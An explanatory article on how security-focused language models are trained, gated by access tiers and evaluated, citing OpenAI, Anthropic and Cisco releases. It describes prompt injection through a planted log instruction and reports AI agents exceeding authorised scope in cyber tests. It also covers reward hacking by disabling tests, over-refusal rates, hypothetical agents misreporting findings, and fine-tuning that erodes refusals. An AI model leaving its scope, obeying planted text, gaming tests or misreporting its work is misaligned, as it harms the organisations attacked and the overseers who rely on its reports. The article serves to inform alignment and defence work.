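# Aligning Security-Focused Language Models and Checking Their Alignment in Production

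## Security-focused language models and the behaviour expected of them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A security-focused language model is one trained or adapted for cybersecurity work, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, sorting alerts from monitoring tools, or analysing how malware works. The term also covers models trained specifically to behave securely when they write code or use tools. Aligning such a model means getting it to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Checking its alignment in production means finding out whether it still behaves that way when real users give it tasks.

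General-purpose models can already do much of this work, but security teams have had trouble using them. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) lists barriers including the restrictive safety guardrails on commercial models, a shortage of clean public security data, and models' tendency to make things up. Some companies also don't want to send their source code to an outside provider. Developers have responded with small models that an organisation runs itself, special versions of the largest commercial models, and coding models trained to write secure code.

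### Three kinds of model

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B family belongs to the small, self-hosted kind. The models are open-weight, so Cisco publishes their parameters (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine the output) and anyone can run a copy. Each has 8 billion parameters and is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After the original base model, Cisco released a chat version in August 2025 and, in January 2026, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (2026), which works through a problem before it answers. On the chat model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Cisco recommends it for jobs such as alert triage, incident summaries, attack simulation and configuration checks, and says it is intended for organisations that want to keep their data in-house.

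An 8-billion-parameter model can perform about as well as a much larger one on narrow tests. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), the reasoning version scored 75.3% at matching vulnerability records to the type of weakness behind them, against 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It scored slightly lower than the larger model on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, at 69.1% against 71.4%. Both tests measure knowledge and have fixed answers. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) caution that such results don't show whether a model suits practical work.

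A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control of it, because nobody can recall a downloaded model or monitor how it is used. Cisco was more careful with Antares, a newer family of models that search code for known vulnerabilities. It lets only verified defenders download the two smaller models and has held back the largest, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). By contrast, the developers of DeepHat, an open model for attack simulation and exploit development, deliberately left it uncensored.

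OpenAI's cyber models are variants of a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. The company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and described it as "cyber-permissive". Such a model refuses fewer security requests that could help either attackers or defenders. The line between the requests a model carries out and those it refuses is its refusal boundary.

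Training can make a security model more permissive, more capable, or both, and OpenAI's releases have differed in this respect. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, which OpenAI also trained to find unknown vulnerabilities and chain exploits together. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on the general model GPT-6 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above its predecessor's "High". According to OpenAI figures reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix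 Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities it had reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. A wrong decision by a model this capable can do far more damage than the same decision by an 8-billion-parameter chat assistant.

OpenAI runs these models on its own systems and offers tiered access to approved customers only. This lets it add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights, such as account checks and classifiers that screen requests.

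Secure-code models, by contrast, are expected to write safe code without being asked, because their users are mostly ordinary programmers who never mention security. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database. Unsafe code inserts the name directly into the database command, so an attacker can enter their own command in the name field. A model trained for secure code passes the name separately, as data. Kassianik and colleagues treat secure code generation as a separate line of research and did not design Foundation-Sec-8B for coding, so a high score on security knowledge is weak evidence that a model writes safe code.

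### Why security is a hard case

Much of what security professionals ask for is dual-use, meaning that the same answer is useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability) lets a defender confirm that a patch holds, but an attacker can use the same program to break in.

In an example published by OpenAI, a user asked for an exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, which many websites use. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards declined and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The next request was to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 declined this even for a vetted defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and verified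 it on a local test service. OpenAI picked these cases to explain its programme, so they aren't measurements, but they show how hard it is to tell defenders from attackers. Either could have worded the first request the same way, so OpenAI had to rely on what it knew about the account. A self-hosted model doesn't have that account information, and Cisco warns on its Hugging Face page that its model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend.

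Caution leads to over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate work because it resembles harmful work. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, including exploit chains and authentication bypass. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. When OpenAI removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, its completion rate rose only to 2.0%, which suggests that nearly all of these refusals came from the model's training. The test measures only how often a model responds, so it doesn't show whether some of those requests should have been refused.

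A security model reads phishing emails, malware, server logs and web pages, much of which attackers wrote or influenced. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in that material to redirect the model. For example, a log entry might contain an instruction for any AI system to mark the alert as harmless. The model receives its user's instructions and the log as one stream of text, so it has to infer from context which parts to follow. Any assistant that reads web pages has this problem, but a security model routinely handles text from attackers.

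### Five behaviours to test

"Aligned" is too vague to test, so for a security-focused model it helps to break it into five behaviours that can each be checked.

For example, a company hires a security firm to test its web server. The firm gives the job to an agent, which is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as a scanner or a command line. The company permits the agent to probe that one server and to prove that any flaw it finds is real, but forbids it to touch the payment server on the same network.

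1. The model helps with legitimate security work. The agent fails if it won't send a test input to the login page because the input looks like an attack. The flaw then stays where it is.
2. It declines misuse. Suppose an employee of the firm asks the agent to copy the customers' passwords so that he can sell them. An agent that complies has failed, however skilfully it tested the server. Even for vetted users of GPT-5.5, OpenAI continues to block credential theft, stealth and malware deployment.
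3. Its output is secure and correct. The agent finds a real flaw and writes a patch, but the patch blocks only the exact input used in the test. An attacker who changes one character gets through.
4. It stays within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person in charge has permitted, and it ignores planted instructions. The agent might find a password that also opens the payment server and log in. Or it might read a web page with hidden text telling it to send its findings to an outside address, and do so. Nobody in charge asked for either.
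5. It reports its findings truthfully. The agent fails if it describes a flaw as confirmed when its exploit never ran, inflates the severity, or leaves out that it went into the payment server.

The agent can fail at any one of these and pass the other four. The distinction between the second and the fourth matters most for the rest of the subject. In misuse, a person wants something harmful and the model goes along. When an agent leaves its scope, the user may be honest and the model causes the harm, so checking the user's identity doesn't prevent it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute informed OpenAI of 19 events in which models had exceeded the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, although the task prompt had identified the networks that were in scope. OpenAI has since reported much better results for GPT-6 Cyber, which left an out-of-scope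 service alone in 99.93% of tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*.

Reporting can also lag behind technical skill. OpenAI scored its models on finding vulnerabilities, demonstrating them and writing them up, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it came from. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Missing detail doesn't make a report false, but it does make it harder for a maintainer to decide what to fix first.

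Some of the behaviours also conflict. A model that refuses every request never helps an attacker but is useless to a defender, so the refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate on legitimate ones.

### How training produces behaviour

Pre-training comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Somani and Cherukuri, 2025) describes how the training program hides the last word of a passage, has the model predict it, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers of a security model may continue the process on security documents, as Cisco did with about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is a base model, which knows a great deal but has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with another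 question.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to respond to prompts. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, which can be a refusal, and train the model to reproduce those responses. This dataset is far smaller than the pre-training text because good examples are expensive to make. Weerawardhena and colleagues argue against using this stage to teach new security facts, since earlier research suggests this makes a model more likely to invent things.

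Fine-tuning on example answers shows a model what to imitate, but gives no direct signal about which of two plausible answers is better. Preference optimisation provides that signal. It trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains directly on the pairs and avoids a more complicated multi-stage process. Such pairs are hard to find for security. In 2025, Weerawardhena and colleagues knew of no high-quality cybersecurity dataset for judging alignment with human preferences.

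In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human judgements or from a second model that imitates them. Security work also offers many checkable rewards, which a program computes from objective results, such as whether a patch passes its tests or an exploit runs. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by disabling the test its patch should pass. Developers use the names of training methods loosely. Cisco's Hugging Face page lists reinforcement learning from human feedback for its chat model, while the technical report names DPO and groups it with reinforcement learning.

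### The order of work

Before training, someone has to specify which requests the model should carry out, for whom, and on which systems. Developers then train the model and test it on prepared tasks, including attempts to break it. They can also replay production conversations, having the new model answer requests that users made to an earlier one and examining what it does. After release, automated reviewers and people look for misuse and for actions outside the model's permissions, and developers use the findings to improve the earlier steps. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing, and trained the model to be more cautious about which requests it accepts from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

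The kind of model determines who carries out each step. OpenAI trains and hosts GPT-6 Cyber, so it can do all five, although its customers still have to define the scope of each job. Cisco can specify, train and test Foundation-Sec-8B, but conversations with the model stay on the machines of the organisation running it, so that organisation has to handle replay and monitoring. Cisco advises it to add a separate safety filter and have security professionals review the output before anyone acts on it.

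## Deciding what the model should do, and for whom

Before training starts, someone has to write down the intended behaviour precisely enough that two reviewers would treat the same request the same way. "Help defenders and refuse attackers" is too vague, because both may ask for the same exploit. The policy should define classes of request, what counts as evidence that a user is authorised to do the work, and how the model should respond to each combination. Developers can then use the policy to label training examples, set up classifiers and score tests, and some also train the model directly on the written rules.

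### Classes of request

A policy writer can sort security requests by how directly the answer could cause damage. For a web server, the classes might run as follows:

1. Explanation: how a published flaw works and which versions have it.
2. Detection: a rule that spots attempts to use the flaw in the server's logs.
3. Vulnerability discovery: a search of the server's code for flaws that nobody has reported.
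4. Exploit validation: a working exploit, run against a test copy to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch holds.
5. Action against a live target: the same exploit, run against a server that people are using.

Explanation and detection cause few arguments. Vulnerability discovery is harder to classify, because a program's owner and someone planning to attack it would run the same search. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allowed searches of source code but blocked scans of compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit generation, according to SecurityWeek. Presumably it treated source code differently because owners have their source code and outsiders often don't, although anyone can read the source of open-source software. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 listed code review and patching under default access, vulnerability validation and malware analysis under access for verified defenders,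 and exploit development and penetration testing under GPT-5.5-Cyber.

A model can comply with a request, refuse it, or give a safer substitute, such as a scanner in place of an exploit. OpenAI calls this substitute a safe completion. When Opus 5's classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic's apps passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Some requests stay off limits whatever the user's credentials. OpenAI prohibits even vetted users from data exfiltration, destructive testing, persistence (keeping a hidden foothold in a system) and exploiting third parties' systems.

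### Evidence of authorisation

Anyone can type "I have permission to test this server", and the model has no way to check. Developers therefore rely on facts established outside the conversation. They can verify a user's identity and employer once, when the user applies. But they would have to confirm the server owner's consent again for every job, so they largely take the customer's word for it.

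Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a customer published, shows the limits of approving users by organisation. The approval lifts the default blocks on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing for one organisation, identified by its account number, but doesn't name the systems it may test. A testing firm with this approval would have the same looser safeguards if it entered the address of a company that never hired it. In May 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

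Customers can close part of this gap. OpenAI advises them to specify the permitted systems and actions, and to enforce those limits with permission profiles in Codex, its coding agent. A program can check these profiles, which it can't do with a contract kept on file.

### One request from three people

Suppose that someone asks a model to validate CVE-2025-55182, the React vulnerability described earlier. The table shows how a policy might treat the request.

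| Who asks | What the developer knows | Write an exploit and run it on a local test copy | Run it against a live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Only what the request contains | Decline, and offer a version scanner, detection rules and upgrade advice | Decline |
| Verified defender | Identity and defensive role | Do it | Decline, and help plan a check of the organisation's own systems without the exploit |
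| Contracted tester | Identity, employer and approval for offensive work | Do it | Do it for systems the client has put in scope, and decline for any others |

Most of these entries match the responses OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The condition about the client's scope is stricter than OpenAI's example, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack even though the prompt didn't say who owned the address.

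The policy restricts honest users too. An anonymous administrator can find out whether her server runs a vulnerable version, but the model won't give her an exploit to test her patch. It may also refuse a verified defender's request about a live server that the defender owns. A developer might accept both restrictions because a mistake about a live target harms someone outside the conversation.

### Access tiers and vetting

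OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, for work like code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models, for exploit validation and authorised security testing. Both tiers are open to individuals and organisations.

Applicants go through identity checks and make legal attestations about their work, and OpenAI restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since September 2026, it has also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices needed to log in. These help prevent a thief from taking over a vetted account and getting its permissions. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires requests sent through its programming interface to come from approved networks by default, according to Riley (2026),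 in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI first gave the model to a select group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier over the following weeks.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program, which it reorganised into three tiers in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join each:

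- Defense Access covers incident investigation, malware analysis and vulnerability validation. Security teams can apply, as can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems that the customer is authorised to assess. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take a few weeks. Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, including the deployment of ransomware.
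- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Red Team Access also has stricter account checks than Defense Access. It requires business verification, phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials, while Defense Access requires identity verification, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

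Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. This is awkward for a team investigating a break-in, because their prompts may contain confidential logs. Anthropic has made a temporary exception for some organisations already approved to use its top models without retention, and plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

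Google also put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, as Riley notes.

### Retraining the model or loosening its safeguards

A developer can make a model more permissive by retraining it or by relaxing the system-level safeguards around it. OpenAI does both. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model unchanged. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 Sol to produce GPT-5.6-Cyber.

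How well each method works depends on where the refusals come from. The completion rates given earlier come from the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, an internal OpenAI test that also covers privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than an account should have). The table lists these rates with each model's access tier.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
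| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards determined how often the same model succeeded. Anthropic gave it five attempts at each of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%, which is effectively the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

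The two companies used different tests, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the change within each test suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of advanced work come mostly from its training, while Opus 5.5's come mostly from the safeguards around it.

Anthropic treats its most capable models similarly. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, with its restrictions on, for tasks such as finding flaws in their own source code. Only customers in the verification programme can use Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic adjusts its safeguards to each customer's tier.

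Loosening safeguards is practical because the developer can do it for one customer, reverse it the same day, and maintain a single model. But the safeguards may be almost the only barrier to misuse. Someone who stole a Red Team account would have a model that completed two-thirds of the attack scenarios in Anthropic's test.

Retraining can make a model more skilled as well as more permissive, but the new model needs separate testing, and the results can be uneven. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused so often that security researchers complained. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark. On ExploitBench, a harder test that leaves more of a browser engine's defences switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*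 reported that the new model won at every task, but OpenAI's results contradict this. A team that moves from Blue to Red gets far fewer refusals but not always a more skilful model.

### Why a 95% completion rate doesn't show alignment

The completion rate comes from a test of advanced work that mostly belongs in Daybreak Red, so it doesn't measure everyday usefulness. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described the test as covering the requests that defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. If that were right, GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse about 98% of ordinary defensive work even under Daybreak Blue, the tier that OpenAI recommends to most defenders. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and TechRadar could not verify the figures independently.

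Even if the figures are accurate, a high score doesn't show that a model is aligned, because a model that obeyed everyone would score 100%. The right score depends on who is asking. A score of 1.5% may be about right under the policy for anonymous users, but a model with that score would be useless to a contracted tester. To show alignment, a developer would have to compare the model's responses with the policy for each kind of user, including its responses to requests it should refuse.

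In one of OpenAI's published examples, the prompt asks for a Mac tool that bypasses the password store's permission prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so someone who steals them may be able to take over the user's account. The prompt doesn't mention a client, a test or authorization. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. OpenAI presents this as an example of reduced refusals, and a red team could well need such a tool to show a client what a thief could do. But the decision to help rests entirely on the vetting of the account that sent the prompt. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* argues that OpenAI is relying more on access control and less on the model's refusals.

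A high completion rate also doesn't show that a model stays within its authorised scope. In the test behind GPT-6 Cyber's 99.93% result, OpenAI gave models a difficult assignment surrounded by services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of advanced requests, attacked those services in 5.51% of graded runs, according to Riley. These runs did not include the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations.

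### The dispute over restricted access

The developers mainly argue that they can't yet separate good uses from bad ones reliably enough to give everyone full access. Safeguards for dual-use skills are difficult to make both strong and precise. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to its Mythos models while withholding them from the public. When describing its plans to expand the project, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the models' cyber capabilities.

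Glasswing's results give this argument some support. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. Developers had released only about 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico. If attackers had used the same models over those months, they could have found many of these flaws before anyone fixed them. The counts are rough because they come from a survey of some partners, who classified their findings differently.

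OpenAI has argued for wider access than Anthropic originally gave. In its April 2026 action plan, it rejected limiting such models to a small group of approved partners and proposed equipping trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI would still restrict access, which it says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

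Defenders complain that these restrictions stop them from working when speed matters most. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. The agents that carried out the attack ran on comparable models.

Smaller developers have had trouble even finding a way to apply for access. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable because most prompts triggered a block. Anthropic told the developer to ask Cursor for access, and Cursor replied that it was still working on this and would offer access to enterprise teams first. This is one person's account, but neither company had given the developer a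 way to apply at the time.

Some researchers also argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch). This argument gets stronger as the gap between open-weight and restricted models narrows, because the restrictions then keep less from attackers and mostly slow down people who follow the rules.

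Both companies have responded by giving more people access. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue fixes the problem that Hugging Face's responders had. OpenAI is extending early access to GPT-6 Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support for defenders. Anthropic gives qualifying organisations Defense Access while they wait for a Red Team decision. It also now lets users of participating third-party tools apply through an enrolment link, which is what the Cursor user had been looking for.

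These changes only partly address the complaint about waiting lists. A review that takes a few days is reasonable for planned work but far too slow for a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night. The company needs approval before the incident, but organisations without a dedicated security team are the least likely to have applied. Independent penetration testers still can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, although they can apply for Daybreak Red. A self-hosted model such as Foundation-Sec-8B can serve as a fallback because it has no waiting list and keeps the logs in-house, but it is much less capable than the models that require vetting.

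## Fine-tuning on security examples without losing safe behaviour

A written policy affects a model only after developers turn it into training examples. For the web-server job described earlier, one supervised fine-tuning example might pair a request for a detection rule with a working rule, and another might pair a request for customers' passwords with a refusal. Training on such pairs can also make a model less safe, because the updates that teach it security work can weaken refusals that an earlier developer trained into it.

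### Choosing a starting model

A developer can start from a base model or from a chat model that already follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. Cisco fine-tuned its own base model, Foundation-Sec-8B, into the chat model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. The base model had no trained refusals that fine-tuning could weaken, but Cisco had to teach it all of the chat behaviour.

The security company Trend Micro built its Primus models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, so they inherited Meta's training. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested these models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as answering in a particular file format. Meta's chat model scored 79.1%, while Primus-Base, which Trend Micro had trained further on security text, scored 68.6%. A version that Trend Micro tuned on instructions and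 merged with Meta's chat model recovered to 73.8%. IFEval doesn't test refusals, but the scores show that further training on security text can weaken abilities a model already had.

### Writing the examples

Few teams can afford to have experts write thousands of answers by hand, so most generate them with a larger model and discard the bad ones. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small dataset made this way. The team designed 496 security tasks, such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command, and had GPT-4o answer them. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers and dropped those that weren't helpful enough. This filter is reasonable for defensive tasks, but it wouldn't catch an answer that helped an attacker.

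*CyberPal.AI*, by Levi, Allouche and colleagues at IBM, used expertise earlier in the process. Experts wrote question templates, along with programs that filled them from public security databases without a language model. These databases already record how their entries are connected. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, is a catalogue of attackers' methods that links each piece of malware to the techniques it uses, and each technique to the goal it serves. For material that needed explaining, such as detection rules, the team gave a larger model the meaning of each field, had it explain the rule step by step, and checked the result automatically. They also included pairs of unrelated entries so that the model being trained would learn to recognise when there is no connection. This produced 152,874 examples, which the team then expanded with generated examples grounded in the source documents.

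Templates tie each answer to a fact that someone can look up, but they produce many questions of the same form. The CyberPal.AI models improved on their starting models by up to 24% on average in tests that matched the training tasks, and by up to 10% on public security benchmarks. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the models' familiarity with the form of the questions.

Cisco also relied on generated examples. It generated candidate answers, kept those that passed automated checks, and graded the questions by difficulty. Weerawardhena and colleagues don't give the number of examples or the share of each type, so another team can follow the general approach but can't reproduce it exactly.

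### Mixing the data and removing test questions

A training set usually combines security tasks with examples of safe refusals and general conversation, which helps the model keep its broader abilities. In the Primus instruction set, 339 of the 835 examples are multi-turn general conversations. Cisco limited the amount of security data because its base model already had security knowledge. The team also found that training on many security examples made it harder to tell from knowledge tests whether a model had generalised or had just seen similar questions, and that a varied dataset helped the model retain what it knew.

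Ready-made safety data is of limited help for security models. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched eight public training sets for security prompts, using 795 keywords and then a classifier. They estimated that only 0.68% of prompts in the safety portion of the Nemotron dataset concerned cybersecurity. Training on this data teaches a model to refuse in general, but gives it few examples near the line between validating an exploit and attacking someone. Developers have to create those examples from their own policy. The examples should include legitimate requests that look harmful, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions an exploit.

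The developer also has to remove test questions from the training set, because a model that has seen the answers will score well whether or not it has learned the skill. Cisco's team searched for overlap in stages:

1. Look for test questions that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Look for partial copies, by comparing runs of eight tokens and flagging a question if more than half of its tokens match a training passage.
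3. Look for paraphrases, by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flagging pairs with a similarity between 0.8 and 0.95.
4. Have a language model judge a sample of the flagged pairs.

The search found that one public dataset, Primus-Reasoning, contained exact copies of 83.1% of the questions in CTIBench-RCM, a test of matching vulnerability records to their underlying weaknesses. Yu and colleagues had openly built the dataset by having OpenAI's o1-preview solve questions from that benchmark and keeping its correct solutions. If a model were trained on the dataset, its CTIBench-RCM score would mostly measure how well it had memorized the answers.

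Paraphrases are harder to judge because security texts share a lot of vocabulary. The similarity search flagged 28% of the questions in another benchmark, CyberMetric-500, as overlapping with the general dataset Tülu 3, but the language model confirmed only 0.6%. One borderline match was between a test question about the security risk of comparing text using the "==" operator and an ordinary explanation of how "==" and "===" differ in JavaScript. Developers should run the same search on their refusal tests, because a high refusal rate is weak evidence of safe behaviour if the safety examples contain the test's harmful prompts.

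### What the training minimises

As in pre-training, the model predicts one token at a time, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the correct token. The average penalty over the answer is the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the parameters. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, write the standard loss for one conversation in this form:

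$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(u_t \mid u_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $u_t$ is the token at position $t$, $u_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token with its current parameters $\theta$. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the request, so only the answer counts toward the penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

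The formula has no term for safety. It treats every answer in the dataset as correct, so if an answer explains how to spread ransomware, the model lowers its loss by learning to give that explanation. Unless the dataset contains refusals, the formula also doesn't penalize the model if it stops refusing harmful requests.

### What Foundation-Sec gained and lost

After supervised fine-tuning, Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct further with preference optimisation. The finished model scored 69.2% on CTIBench-RCM, compared with 55.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 65.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It also beat the Llama model on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, by 64.4% to 61.7%. But it scored between 1.3 and 3.8 points lower than the Llama model on the other four security benchmarks, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 60.2%.

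The new model was better at conversation than Meta's chat model. It won 35.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge estimates which answers people would prefer, while Meta's model won 24.5%. But AlpacaEval 2 asks general questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues couldn't measure whether analysts would prefer the model's answers on security, because they knew of no good dataset of human preferences for cybersecurity like those for medicine and law.

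Cisco gave its model basic instruction tuning but no dedicated safety training. The model still refused or safely handled 92% of 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a general safety test, a higher rate than Meta's chat model achieved. The prompts made no attempt to trick the model, and Cisco hadn't trained it to resist jailbreaks or prompt injection. Cisco also supplies default instructions to refuse requests for malware, but whoever runs the model can edit them. This result is therefore a reasonable sign that the model refuses obvious misuse, but weak evidence of how it would respond to a determined attacker.

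### How security data can weaken refusals

Cisco's result shows that a security model can keep a basic level of safety, but researchers at the University of Kent found that a model can lose most of that safety when its training data describes attacks. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers about malware, phishing and other attacks. They call this data pseudo-malicious because it gives step-by-step descriptions and program outlines but no working harmful code.

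The team tested each model with garak, an open-source tool that sends a model adversarial prompts and records how often it responds badly. The 14,395 test prompts covered seven of the ten categories in a widely used list of language-model risks. The team then had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the training data, keeping the technical content of each pair but adding a warning about misuse, a statement of the legal limits, and an explanation of how defenders could use the information. They trained fresh copies of the four models on the rewritten data.

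The table gives the range of failure rates across the four models, so lower is better.

| Test category | Before fine-tuning | Original attack data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.8–9.5% | 63.2–72.0% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 15.4–19.0% | 55.6–63.0% | 11.0–13.4% |
| Data and model poisoning | 11.8–14.0% | 69.5–75.0% | 11.0–12.8% |
| Improper output handling | 8.4–10.0% | 48.5–53.0% | 4.5–6.1% |
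| Excessive agency | 12.8–15.5% | 61.8–66.0% | 9.0–11.7% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 20.0–22.8% | 61.9–68.0% | 6.2–8.1% |
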